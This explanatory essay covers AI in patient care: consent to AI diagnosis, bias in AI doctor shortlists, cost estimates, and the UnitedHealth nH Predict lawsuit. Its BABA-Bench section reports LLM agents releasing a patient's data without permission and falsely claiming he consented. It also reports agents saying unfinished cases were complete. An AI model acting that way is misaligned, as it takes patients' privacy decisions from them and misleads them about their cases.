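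Suppose the knee patient never uses a chatbot, but the hospital uses an AI to grade the X-ray. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) argues that informed consent covers how a diagnosis is made, at least when an AI reaches it without mandatory human review. Patients who do not know that an AI is involved cannot refuse it or ask for a person to check the result.

But patients do not normally approve the methods used to reach a diagnosis. The knee patient, for example, is not asked to consent to the laboratory's blood analyser. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, a 2023 study of AI in a UK clinical pathway, notes that professionals decide how to process samples and which tests to run. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare*, a 2024 paper, rejects the idea that AI calls for a different model of consent.

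The existing model of informed consent can probably handle most cases. It already covers risks and alternatives, so the use of AI is relevant when it changes a risk or an option that the patient might weigh. An AI changes little if it only suggests a grade for an X-ray that a radiologist reads carefully, but the patient should be told if an AI clears the X-ray and nobody else looks at it.

Before an autonomous eye test such as IDx-DR, it would be useful to tell patients that no doctor checks a negative result, that the test misses about 13 in 100 people who have the disease, and that an eye specialist can do the examination instead. A nurse could explain this in half a minute. A notice that "we use AI in your care" would not be enough.

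Legal duties to tell patients vary, and many are weak or unclear:

- **California:** Assembly Bill 489, signed in October 2025, forbids developers and deployers of AI to use words or design features that imply that a licensed professional is providing the care. As Chen and colleagues describe it, state licensing boards can investigate violations. The ban stops a chatbot from posing as a nurse, but that is different from requiring a hospital to disclose that an AI graded an X-ray.
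- **European Union:** patients have a right to adequate information, but it was unclear in 2024 whether this obliges professionals to disclose every use of AI in a medical decision, according to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, an analysis of EU data protection law.
- **Ghana, Tanzania and Zambia:** all three have national AI strategies, but Brown and Yamoah found no enforceable duty in them to tell patients that an AI is assessing them.

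Utah's agreement with Doctronic, which makes patients acknowledge the AI first, is stricter than any of these.

### Refusing AI, or insisting on it

A patient who learns about the AI may not want it. Participants in focus groups for *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* wanted to be able to opt out, and to dispute or correct an AI's recommendations. Focus groups can show what matters to people, but estimating how many agree would take a well-worded representative survey. The question "Should a doctor or an AI have the final say over your treatment?" leaves out the patient, who already has the right to refuse. Many people who answer "a doctor" might choose "me, with a doctor's advice" if that were an option.

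Some bioethicists have proposed a right to refuse medical decisions made by AI or with its help, partly to protect privacy. The 2024 analysis found no explicit right of this kind in EU or Council of Europe law. A proposed EU charter of digital patients' rights would include this right and a right to meaningful human contact, according to *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*. In the UK, patients can refuse treatment because they distrust the AI behind it, but it is less clear whether they can stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse a tissue sample.

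Patients don't have to be right about AI for the argument that they may refuse it to hold. They may refuse an operation, so it would be odd if they had to accept an AI's reading of an X-ray because it is more accurate. But refusing AI takes up a radiologist's time, whereas refusing an operation frees a surgeon's. A screening programme can easily provide standard double reading of mammograms if a few women ask for it, but if half of them do, the programme loses much of the time that AI saved, and other women may wait longer.

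*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* offers a sensible compromise: clinicians should find out what the patient objects to, disclose where an LLM materially contributes, work out which uses they can reasonably avoid, and explain the consequences, such as a slower review. Patients should not be treated worse for refusing, but a hospital does not necessarily have to maintain a complete service without AI. Finding out what the patient objects to is particularly useful, because a patient who says "no AI" may only object to a company storing their records.

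Patients may also want an AI that the hospital does not use. A right to demand particular software would be hard to defend, since patients cannot compel a doctor to provide a treatment. But they can get a cheap second opinion by putting their own results into a chatbot and asking the doctor about any disagreement. In Sichuan, about four in five surveyed users said they had told their doctor about the chatbot. If the doctor disagrees with the chatbot, the patient can still ask another doctor.

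### Asking for a person to check

Brown and Yamoah's proposals are for places where there may be no other doctor to ask. They describe software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania, eye and tuberculosis screening in Zambia, and chatbots in Ghana that assess symptoms over mobile phones. The Tanzanian software is valuable where radiologists are scarce largely because it can work without internet access or a trained reader on site.

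They propose three minimum conditions for such systems. Staff or the system should tell patients, in their own language, that a computer has analysed their data. A patient or clinician should be able to have a person review the output before anyone acts on it. Patients should also get an explanation they can understand of what the system found and why.

A health worker could meet the first and third conditions in a short conversation. However, the evidence that patients lack this information is incomplete. Brown and Yamoah acknowledge that nobody has systematically studied what patients in the region understand about these systems, and for Zambia they rely partly on the lack of discussion of it in published accounts.

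Human review is the difficult condition. If the nearest radiologist is a day's travel away, requiring review of the software's results could leave people with no screening at all. Brown and Yamoah list the feasibility of review in poorly equipped clinics as a question for future research. A right to request review also does little for the patients who need it most. A person with a positive result will usually have further tests anyway, but someone whose tuberculosis the software missed has little reason to question a negative result. A rule to retest anyone still coughing a few weeks later, whatever the software found, would protect that patient without requiring them to suspect a mistake.

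### When a choice is real

A patient has a real choice when they understand how the options differ and could accept either. A man deciding between monitoring and surgery for prostate cancer has a real choice once someone has explained that the cancer could spread under monitoring and that surgery could cause urinary leakage. So does a woman who can have her mammogram read by an AI this week or by a radiologist next week. If the radiologist's reading would take six months, her agreement to the AI means much less. The AI reading may still be good care, but the screening programme should justify it with evidence of its accuracy rather than her consent.

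Asking patients to catch mistakes they cannot see only shifts responsibility onto them. The participant who described a "terrible" headache was told to consult a professional if it persisted or got worse, which left someone with a possible brain haemorrhage to decide when the headache was bad enough to seek help. Andrew Bean argues that users should not necessarily have to ask the perfect question, and the results from Breda and colleagues suggest that they don't need to, because a developer can make the system ask them questions instead.

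Jensen and Meckling's principle that decisions should go to whoever has the relevant knowledge leads to the same division. The knee patient knows what another year of limping would mean, and should decide whether an operation is worth it. The hospital, unlike the patient, can find out how often the AI misreads knees like theirs, so it should decide whether the AI's reading is reliable enough to use, and tell the patient if no radiologist will look at the image.

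## Who chooses the doctor or hospital when an AI makes the shortlist?

If the knee patient decides an operation is worth it, the next decision is who should perform it. The patient has the formal right to choose, but usually picks from names someone else has supplied. Family doctors and insurers have long supplied most of these names, and now an AI assistant can supply them too. Suppose 60 surgeons within reach replace knees and the assistant names three. The patient can turn down all three, but is unlikely to choose one of the other 57 without having heard of them.

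Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, call this the "referral layer". A page of search results also favours whoever is at the top, but it shows about ten options, while an assistant's answer often contains only three. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the patient is an uninformed principal who does best to follow the agent, here the AI, so it matters a lot whether the AI's ranking reflects what the patient wants.

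### How many people find a doctor this way?

The best surveys do not report how many people use AI to find a doctor. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports a representative survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. It found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor, but finding a doctor was not among the eight. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), also based on a representative survey, gives no figure for it either.

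Probably about one US adult in ten has used an AI chatbot for needs such as finding a provider. In Rock Health's December 2025 survey of 8,000 adults, reported in *The tortoise and the hare of care*, 32% had used chatbots for health information, and almost a third of those had used them for such needs. EMARKETER's *Gemini brings agentic healthcare booking to users with Zocdoc integration* gives a similar share, 28% of people who use AI for health information. Rock Health matched its sample to the US Census, but it invests in digital health companies, which benefit if demand looks strong.

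A much higher figure comes from rater8, a company that helps medical practices manage their online reputations. According to TechTarget's *Almost half of patients use AI for online provider search* (2026), 47% of rater8's respondents had used AI to find a provider, up from 31% at the end of 2025. EMARKETER's *AI is shaping consumer decisions to switch doctors* reports that 36% called AI influential in choosing a doctor, while 32% said the same of a doctor's referral. But the sample of 992 adults looks unusual. Among people aged 45 to 60, 64% said they had used AI to find a doctor, while Pew found that only 32% of those aged 50 to 64 used chatbots for any of the eight health reasons in its survey.

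### What moves the recommendation?

Real doctors with high ratings may also charge more or work at better-known hospitals, so a list of recommended doctors does not show which of these factors influenced the AI. Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, avoided this problem by showing each model profiles of five invented family doctors. They asked the model to recommend one to a patient and briefly explain why. The patient was new in town, managing a chronic condition, or uninsured and paying out of pocket.

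Every profile described a board-certified doctor who was nearby and accepting new patients. Gillani and Baig varied everything else at random, including the order of the profiles and the doctors' names, which they chose to suggest a gender and an ethnicity. Because the attributes varied independently, they could measure each attribute's effect as the average difference between how often the models chose profiles with it and profiles without it. They ran 3,024 sets of profiles on six small open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, repeated some under altered conditions, and collected 40,068 usable responses.

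A model choosing at random would pick each doctor 20% of the time. The table shows how much each change raised or lowered that rate. An attribute's importance is the gap between its best and worst versions, divided by the sum of these gaps for all attributes.

| Change to the profile | Effect on the chance of being recommended (percentage points) | Share of total importance |
|---|---|---|
| Patient rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 | 37.7% |
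| Visit fee of $190 instead of $90 | −20.0 | 24.1% |
| 400 reviews instead of 12 | +8.4 | 10.1% |
| Fifth on the list instead of second | −6.8 | 8.2% |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +3.8 | 4.6% |
| South Asian name instead of White | +2.9 | 3.5% |
| Telehealth available | +2.8 | 3.3% |
| Female name instead of male | +2.5 | 3.0% |
| Practice responds to feedback | +2.1 | 2.5% |
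| 28 years in practice instead of 8 | +2.1 | 2.5% |
| University hospital affiliation | +0.3 (could be chance) | 0.4% |

Twenty more years of experience influenced the models' choices no more than responding to feedback did. The profiles contained no information about patients' medical outcomes, so the models chose mainly on satisfaction and price. The importance shares also depend on the range of values Gillani and Baig picked for each attribute. If fees had run from $90 to $400, price would probably have counted for more.

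Doctors with Hispanic names gained 2.8 points over those with White names, and doctors with Black names gained 1.3, while East Asian names made no significant difference. This is the opposite of the discrimination that researchers have found among human employers. However, the models also treated names within the same group differently, so some of the effect may reflect how familiar a particular name was. Doctors in the first three places on the list did about equally well, and those in the last two did worse. These effects imply that if five doctors were otherwise equal, the models would recommend the one listed first to about 218 of every 1,000 patients and the one listed last to about 157.

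These models are weaker than the assistants most patients use today. Gillani and Baig also tried four Claude models from Anthropic, including Fable 5, on 50 of the sets. Ratings and fees again had the most influence, but this time the models chose doctors with East Asian names more often, 31% to 36% of the time, compared with 12% to 19% for White names. A full run would be needed to settle whether this preference is real, because all four models saw the same 50 sets. If the doctors with East Asian names happened to have better ratings in those sets, all four results would be skewed in the same way.

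### Why checking the explanation does not help

Ratings appeared in 57% to 91% of the models' reasons, depending on the model, and price in 42% to 56%. Gender or ethnicity appeared in at most 0.03%, and list position in at most 4%.

Suppose an assistant recommends Dr A, citing a 4.7 rating and a $140 fee. The patient looks up both figures and finds that they are correct. But Dr B, further down the list, has the same rating and fee, and the model might have recommended Dr B if the two had swapped places. The explanation is accurate about Dr A but doesn't account for the choice of Dr A over Dr B. The patient could not discover this by checking more facts about Dr A.

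A single patient cannot detect a bias of two or three points, because it appears only over thousands of choices in which the names vary and everything else stays the same. Developers and regulators can run such tests, and Gillani and Baig propose repeating theirs whenever a new model comes out. A patient who already has a list of surgeons can guard against the bias a little by removing the names, shuffling the list and asking again, but this does not help with surgeons who were left off the list.

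### Which real doctors appear?

In August 2026, Ibrahim and Zaki tested AI shortlists by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with and without web search, for primary care doctors, hospitals and nursing homes in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. They checked the names against the records of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

Without search, only 11% of the recommended doctors matched a clinician in the right city. Nearly half of the other names belonged to real clinicians elsewhere, which makes the mistake hard to spot. With search, 64% matched. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the test counted suburban doctors as missing, and including them raised it to 68%. People often can't tell from an assistant's answer whether it has verified the names.

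With search, the model recommended real doctors, but not noticeably better ones. The nursing homes it recommended were both real and better, averaging 4.44 stars out of five on Medicare's scale, compared with 2.88 for all homes in those areas. Recommended hospitals were about average. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that the model's sources likely explain the difference between nursing homes and doctors. Government sites made up 36% of the citations for nursing homes but 0.3% of those for doctors, for which the model relied on health systems' marketing and booking sites.

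If marketing pages supply the names, large hospital systems should have an advantage. *Why ChatGPT favors hospitals over independent practices* (Woo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mentioned none of 200 randomly chosen independent practices in about 4,950 queries. Woo's company, Halcy, did the research and sells independent practices help with appearing in AI answers, so it gains if they worry about this. Each practice also had only about 25 chances to appear, and the study had no comparison sample of hospital-employed doctors, who might have done badly too. Still, Woo found that hospital staff rosters were the largest source of citations, at 27.5%, which fits with what Ibrahim and Zaki found.

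### Starting from what the patient needs

An assistant could instead use data on the whole course of treatment. Kodan (2026), in *Enabling Episode-Level Transparency in Value-Based Care Through Large Language Model-Driven Provider Directories*, tested a chatbot that matches a patient's request to an "episode" of care, which for a knee replacement would include the tests, the operation and the care afterwards. It then ranks providers by their cost and quality for that episode, taking into account how complex the patient's case is.

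Kodan gave four OpenAI models invented data tables and 87 requests in ordinary language, and told them not to make up providers or prices. All four identified the right episode about 90% of the time, but they ranked the best provider first in only 41% to 60% of cases. Between 10% and 47% of answers included a provider or combination that the tables did not support. GPT-4o did best on both measures, ahead of the newer GPT-5.1.

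Ordinary software can sort a table by price perfectly, so there is little reason to leave that to an LLM. Kodan similarly concludes that the LLM should interpret the request and explain the results, while fixed rules handle the insurance network and check the numbers. Most remaining errors would then come from misunderstanding the patient, which a follow-up question could often fix.

Real quality data would be harder to use than invented tables. A surgeon who replaces 50 knees a year and has a true complication rate of 2% will have no complications in about 36% of years. A surgeon with twice that rate will still have none in about 13%. So a ranking based on one year's results would often put the worse surgeon first. An assistant should say when the difference between two surgeons could be luck.

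### What should decide the order?

The AI should filter its shortlist by clinical fit and insurance. A surgeon who mainly operates on shoulders does not belong on the knee patient's list, however good the reviews, and one outside the insurer's network may be unaffordable. Chatbots usually cannot confirm coverage, as EMARKETER notes, so the patient still needs to check with the insurer before booking.

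The order of the remaining surgeons, like a ranking of treatments, depends on the patient's values. One patient would pay $500 more for a surgeon with better results, while another needs the earliest date. The assistant should ask about these priorities and let the patient re-sort the list. Gillani and Baig found that list position had no measurable effect when the patient was uninsured and price mattered most, which suggests that clear priorities help.

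Payment from doctors should not affect the order, but it already affects who is on some lists. Since August 2026, adults in the US have been able to book appointments inside Google's Gemini assistant through the booking company Zocdoc. *Zocdoc Partners with Google Gemini for Real-Time Healthcare Appointment Booking* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the service covers more than 200,000 providers, all listed on Zocdoc. Zocdoc tells doctors that its standard booking fees apply when patients find them through Gemini. If every doctor paid the same fee, it would not move one listed doctor above another, but patients should know that a surgeon who does not use Zocdoc could not appear among the bookable options.

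Some companies also own the clinics. *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni, 2026) reports that Amazon's health assistant can book patients into the company's own One Medical practices, which have more than 200 sites, and arrange prescription renewals through Amazon Pharmacy. This can be convenient, especially for existing members. But a company that earns money from the visit has a reason to recommend its own clinic, and to recommend a visit the patient may not need. It should at least label its own clinics and show competing ones that pass the same filters.

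### Rules on paying for referrals

The main US federal law here, the Anti-Kickback Statute, makes it a crime to knowingly pay for patient referrals when a federal programme such as Medicare covers the care. The health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) publishes opinions on whether particular arrangements risk breaking the statute.

The OIG has issued two favourable opinions to Zocdoc. The 2019 opinion covered a directory in which doctors paid to be listed and could buy more prominent display, according to the National Law Review. The 2023 opinion covered changes to which doctors appear in search results and in what order, according to JD Supra's *OIG Again Concludes That Online Health Care Provider Marketplace Does Not Violate*. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims explains that the OIG thought the fees implicated the statute because they pay Zocdoc to arrange and recommend care.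 Zocdoc certified that its advertising fees were no higher than market value and did not depend on the business generated.

In a June 2026 opinion, the OIG took a harder line on a different service, software that handles referrals when patients leave hospital. A home health agency was paying a subscription for it. Barnes & Thornburg's *HHS-OIG Issues Unfavorable Advisory Opinion on Pay-to-Play Referral Software Platform Arrangement* (2026) explains that the fees fell outside the legal exemption for referral services because they were not uniform and did not depend only on the cost of running the service. Clark Hill's *OIG Warns That Paying for Preferential Access to Referral Opportunities May Violate* (2026) describes the opinion as a sign of continued scrutiny of arrangements that give paying companies an advantage in obtaining patients.

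None of these opinions dealt with an assistant that names three doctors and books one of them. The favourable ones may not apply to one, because a sponsored result on a search page leaves the other doctors visible below it, while a paid name in a list of three displaces another doctor. The statute also protects only federal programmes, so the knee patient, who at 62 is probably too young for Medicare, may have to rely on state law. Nor does the statute fit companies that own clinics well, since they need not pay anyone else for the referral. For consumer health assistants, Athni describes voluntary pledges on safety and transparency that several technology firms have made to the agency that runs Medicare.

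### Do patients end up with better care?

Nobody has shown whether patients who choose a doctor through AI do better or worse than those who follow a referral. Gillani and Baig used invented doctors, Ibrahim and Zaki checked names and ratings, and Kodan did not measure what happened to patients. Hutnyan (2026) writes in *Patient use of AI chatbots* that researchers know "next to nothing" about patients' own use of AI in their care.

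Speed is the most plausible benefit. Pennic reports that Zocdoc's patients typically see a doctor within 24 to 72 hours, while the average US wait is about 31 days. That comparison overstates Zocdoc's advantage, because people who want an early appointment pick doctors with openings. A surgeon who is available tomorrow is also not necessarily the best one to treat a patient's knee.

An insurer could test an AI shortlist by randomly offering some patients the shortlist and others the usual referral, then comparing their waits, bills and medical results. Differences in waits and bills would appear fairly quickly, but detecting a rise in surgical complications from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 patients in each group.

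## Who stands behind a cost estimate or a refusal to pay?

Once the knee patient has chosen a surgeon, they need to know what the operation will cost and whether the insurer will pay for it. A chatbot can produce a cost estimate in seconds, but it may have looked up some of the inputs and guessed others. For a patient with insurance, the calculation takes four steps:

1. Predict the billing codes, which identify each service on the bill.
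2. Find P, the price the insurer has negotiated with this provider for those codes.
3. Find D, what is left of the deductible, the amount the patient must pay each year before the insurer starts to contribute.
4. Apply c, the coinsurance rate, which is the patient's share of the price above the deductible, and stop at M, the most the patient can still owe that year.

If P is above D, the patient owes the smaller of M and

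D + c(P − D)

Suppose D is $2,000, c is 20% and M is $6,000. A $12,000 knee replacement then costs the patient $2,000 plus 20% of the other $10,000, or $4,000. If the AI wrongly predicts the code for an $18,000 operation, it will estimate the patient's share at $5,200. The $6,000 error in the price adds $1,200 to the patient's estimate, because the insurer pays 80% of the difference.

Mistakes about the deductible matter more, dollar for dollar. If the patient has already paid the whole deductible this year, the $12,000 operation costs them only $2,400. An AI without this information will still estimate $4,000, which is $1,600 too high, so the $2,000 error in D throws the estimate off by more than the $6,000 error in P.

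| Input | How an AI gets it | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Billing codes | Predicts them from the planned operation and the medical record | The surgeon's office and the hospital's billing staff |
| Price (P) | Looks it up in published price files, or guesses from typical prices | The insurer and the hospital |
| Deductible left (D) and remaining cap (M) | Reads them from the insurer's records if it has access, or relies on the patient's memory | The insurer, which knows what it has already processed |
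| Coinsurance rate (c) | Reads it from the plan documents, or guesses | The insurer |

An AI connected to the insurer's records still has to predict the codes, which can change if the surgeon finds something unexpected during the operation. The formula also works only if the provider is in the insurer's network and the insurer agrees to pay.

### Estimates for patients who pay for themselves

US law protects patients best against a low estimate when they are not using insurance. Providers must give these patients a good-faith estimate, a written statement of expected charges. The federal regulation (eCFR, *Requirements for provision of good faith estimates of expected charges*) requires the estimate to list the expected billing codes and the charge for each item. Providers must treat any question about cost as a request for an estimate and supply one within three business days. So if a self-paying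 patient asks a hospital's own chatbot what a knee replacement costs, the hospital probably has to follow up in writing.

A patient can challenge a bill that goes well over the estimate, even though the estimate is not a contract. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, sets out the process in *Dispute a medical bill*. A patient qualifies if a provider charged at least $400 more than its estimate and the first bill is no more than 120 days old. Starting a dispute costs $25, which comes off the bill if the patient wins. An independent reviewer decides whether the patient should pay the estimate, the bill or something in between, according to CMS's *good faith estimate patient provider dispute resolution process*. During the dispute, the provider may not send the bill to debt collectors or threaten to, as CMS's *Providers* explains.

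The reviewer's decision depends largely on what the provider could have foreseen. Suppose a hospital's AI leaves the recovery room out of an estimate for a knee replacement, making the estimate $1,500 too low. The regulation excuses honest errors if the provider corrects them as soon as practicable, but if the operation happens before the correction, the patient can still dispute the bill. Every knee replacement patient needs somewhere to recover, so the hospital could have foreseen the charge, and the reviewer should reduce the bill. This puts the risk of the AI's mistake on the hospital, which can check the AI's work far more easily than the patient can.

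The regulation requires the provider who schedules an operation to collect estimates from the others involved, but CMS's *What is a good faith estimate?* tells patients that an estimate covers only one provider or facility. The $400 threshold also applies to each provider separately, so if the surgeon, the hospital and the anaesthetist each charge $350 more than they estimated, the patient owes an extra $1,050 and cannot dispute any of it.

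### What insurers and hospitals must vouch for

Patients who use their insurance cannot use this dispute process, but federal Transparency in Coverage rules from 2020 require their insurers to offer personal cost estimates online and publish the prices they have negotiated. The government finalised a revision to these rules in October 2026, and it takes effect on December 7.

The published files are a poor source of P for an AI. According to *What comes next for price transparency rules?* from Becker's ASC, researchers found that 91.8% of the prices that 61 insurers listed were "ghost rates", for services the provider would be unlikely to bill for, such as a heart procedure by a psychiatrist. The revised rule is meant to remove these. Mondaq's *The Ghost In The Machine (Readable Files)* reports that the government expects developers to use the files to build better price tools, including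 AI agents.

From March 2027, a named senior official must also attest that the price data is true, accurate and complete. Groom Law Group's *The Price Is Right?* (2026) notes that this requirement was not in the draft rule and that most health plans do not hold the data. A plan can sign an agreement for another party to attest instead. An employer that insures its own staff remains liable if its contractor fails to comply, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. An official who attests to data they cannot check is in much the same position as a radiologist who signs an AI report without looking at the X-ray.

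Even an accurate attestation covers only the published data, not the AI's choice of codes, and it does not guarantee that the patient's bill will match the estimate. The knee patient may get more help from a less publicised part of the rule, which requires insurers to give personal cost figures over the phone as well as online for plan years starting in 2027. The patient can get the codes from the surgeon's office, read them to the insurer and receive a figure based on the right deductible.

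Hospitals publish price files too. Since April 2026, CMS has enforced a requirement that the files include a senior official's attestation and the median, 10th and 90th percentiles of the amounts allowed for each service, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Hospital Price Transparency*. An AI could use these figures to give a range instead of one falsely precise number. If the 10th and 90th percentiles for a knee replacement were $10,000 and $17,000, the patient in the example would owe between $3,600 and $5,000. But many of the files are deficient. By June, the government had warned more than 500 hospitals about missing price information, with possible fines of up to $2 million a year, according to the Associated Press's *Hospitals warned to provide more price information or face fines* (2026).

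The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has added a broader threat. On October 5, 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sent warning letters to 24 health-care companies. The Legal 500's *FTC Warning Letters And Final Transparency In Coverage Rules Mark Latest Steps* (2026) explains the FTC's view that an estimate can be deceptive if it omits the physician's or the facility's fee, because patients may take it for the total. Complying with the CMS rules is no defence. The letters concern what patients are told, so a hospital would be unwise to assume that it is exempt if an AI gives them the information. The letters threaten companies with FTC action but do not entitle any patient to a lower bill.

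The developer of a general chatbot is neither a provider nor an insurer, so it has none of these duties, and the chatbot's estimate binds nobody. The chatbot can still help a patient judge whether an operation is remotely affordable, compare a bill with a good-faith estimate line by line, and draft a dispute. But before booking, the patient should get a figure from the provider or the insurer.

### Do AI tools and estimates help patients?

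There is little evidence on this question. The most relevant study, *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026), gave ChatGPT-5.5 the records of 80 patients awaiting knee replacements at two Chinese hospitals. Without estimating any prices, the model had to list the cost issues a clinician should check or discuss with each patient. For example, a patient with a badly deformed knee may need different implants, and one who lives alone may have to pay for help at home. An expert panel had already drawn up its own list for each patient.

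The model covered 483 of the experts' 569 items (84.9%), but it covered all of them for only 17 patients. It missed four of the eight patients whose arthritis had a cause such as an injury, which can complicate the operation and so change its cost. Twelve of the 716 items it produced were unsafe, affecting nine patients. In one, the model wrote that costs were unlikely to rise much, although the record did not name the planned implant. In another, it inferred that the patient might have money problems, although the record contained no payment information.

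Ma and colleagues ran 24 of the cases three times. Only 70% of the experts' items for those patients appeared in all three runs, so a clinician who relied on one run could miss an item that another run would have included. A clinician could cheaply run the model several times and combine the lists. No clinician used the lists with a patient, so the study did not test whether they led to better conversations.

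Better estimates may not change what patients do, either. In *Association Between Availability of a Price Transparency Tool and Outpatient Spending* (2016), Desai and colleagues studied two large US employers that gave their staff an online price tool. Only about 10% of the staff used it in the first year, and offering it did not reduce spending on outpatient care. A chatbot is easier to use than the tools of that time, so more people might now look up prices. But many might not act on them, because under the formula, once a patient's costs reach the cap, a more expensive hospital costs them nothing extra. In the example, this happens at a price of $22,000. Ma and colleagues also cite evidence that under universal insurance, household finances had no significant effect on whether people with severe knee arthritis chose a knee replacement.

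A cost estimate can help patients even when it doesn't change their decision, because a patient who expects a $4,000 bill can plan for it. Research that counts only switched providers or cancelled operations would not measure this benefit.

### AI agents that deal with insurers for the patient

Besides a cost estimate, some patients need somebody to find out which insurer is responsible, obtain a form from a clinic and chase a supplier. In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) tested whether LLM agents can do this work. They turned 47 real cases from a patient-advocacy platform into simulations and ran each of 14 models three times on every case. Software checked whether the agent achieved what the patient needed, and whether it had permission and evidence for each step.

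The agents achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but they broke at least one rule in 254 (28%) of those 921. Most of the permission failures concerned the patient's consent. In one case, a patient who wanted a mobility scooter allowed the agent to contact his family doctor's office, but the agent also gave his date of birth and insurance number to a wheelchair clinic and told the clinic that he had consented. It ticked a box on a consent form confirming that he had reviewed how to withdraw his permission, although it had never asked him.

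The patient in this case would have got his evaluation and might never have learned about the false statement. An agent like this takes over the decision about who may see a patient's medical information, which clearly belongs to the patient. Telling agents the rule helped only somewhat, as they broke permission rules in 29% of runs when they had read the guidance on consent and in 39% when they had not.

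The agents' final summaries were also unreliable. Of the 717 that clearly claimed the case was complete, 32% came from runs in which something was still outstanding. A patient who wrongly believes an agent has filed an appeal could miss the deadline.

Vasudevan and colleagues did not test human advocates on the same cases, so nobody knows how often people break the same rules. All three researchers are affiliated with Baba, and the cases came from one platform. But when they gave two of the models a safe sequence of steps to follow, the share of runs that succeeded without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. So an agent may already be good enough for a routine task, such as requesting an itemised bill, if somebody has worked out the steps and the patient approves each release of information.

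### How a refusal to pay can undo a treatment decision

Many treatments require prior authorization, an insurer's approval before it will pay. Formally, the insurer decides only about payment, and the doctor and patient still decide about treatment. But if the insurer refuses to cover the knee replacement, the patient owes the full $12,000 instead of $4,000, and possibly more if the negotiated price does not apply. If the patient doesn't have the money, the insurer has in effect decided about treatment too.

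Insurers have a reason to review requests, because doctors sometimes recommend operations that do little good, and other members pay for them through their premiums. But the insurer saves money whenever it refuses, whether or not the patient needed the treatment. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, α, the degree to which the parties' interests align, may be low. Reviews also take up physician and staff time, about 13 hours a week for prior authorization according to an AMA survey cited by Vasudevan and colleagues.

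Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions in 2023 and refused 3.2 million requests, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and insurers reversed more than 80% of the ones appealed.

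These figures suggest that insurers make many mistakes, but they do not show how many. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the 2.8 million refusals that were not appealed may have been sounder. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal or do not know how. Vasudevan and colleagues cite research in which patients with household incomes under $50,000 were among the least likely to contest a refusal. AI could help by drafting appeals cheaply. If it doubled the number of appeals and insurers reversed the refusal in only half of the additional cases, about 190,000 more patients a year would get their treatment covered.

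### The UnitedHealth case

The best-known lawsuit over an insurer's algorithm is about who really made the decisions. In November 2023, the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth over a program called nH Predict. The program compares a patient with about six million others to estimate how long they will need care after leaving hospital. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

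The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the lawsuit. The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. For 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 refusals would not have been reviewed on appeal, so the true error rate could be anything from under 1% to nearly 100%.

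UnitedHealth denies that the program decides anything. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that a spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth company, told Becker's that the program is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow CMS criteria and the terms of the plan. This could be formally true even if the program had most of the authority in practice. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. Staff had almost no room for their own judgement if the target applied to each patient, and if it applied to an average, they could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's.

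The judge found that federal law blocked several of the plaintiffs' claims but let their contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the contract claims concern whether the company kept that promise. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about this care, but it does not have to disclose the program's source code or the data behind it. The staff's incentives are probably better evidence than the code of whether UnitedHealth kept its promise, because a crude prediction does little harm if staff are free to ignore it.

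The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using its subsidiary naviHealth and naviHealth's nH Predict in 2019. Other policy changes at the time could explain some of the rise. The court ordered the company to produce documents going back to 2017, which should help separate the effects of those changes from the effects of naviHealth and nH Predict.

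No court has yet decided whether the program replaced the clinicians. Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to request class-action status and expects the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

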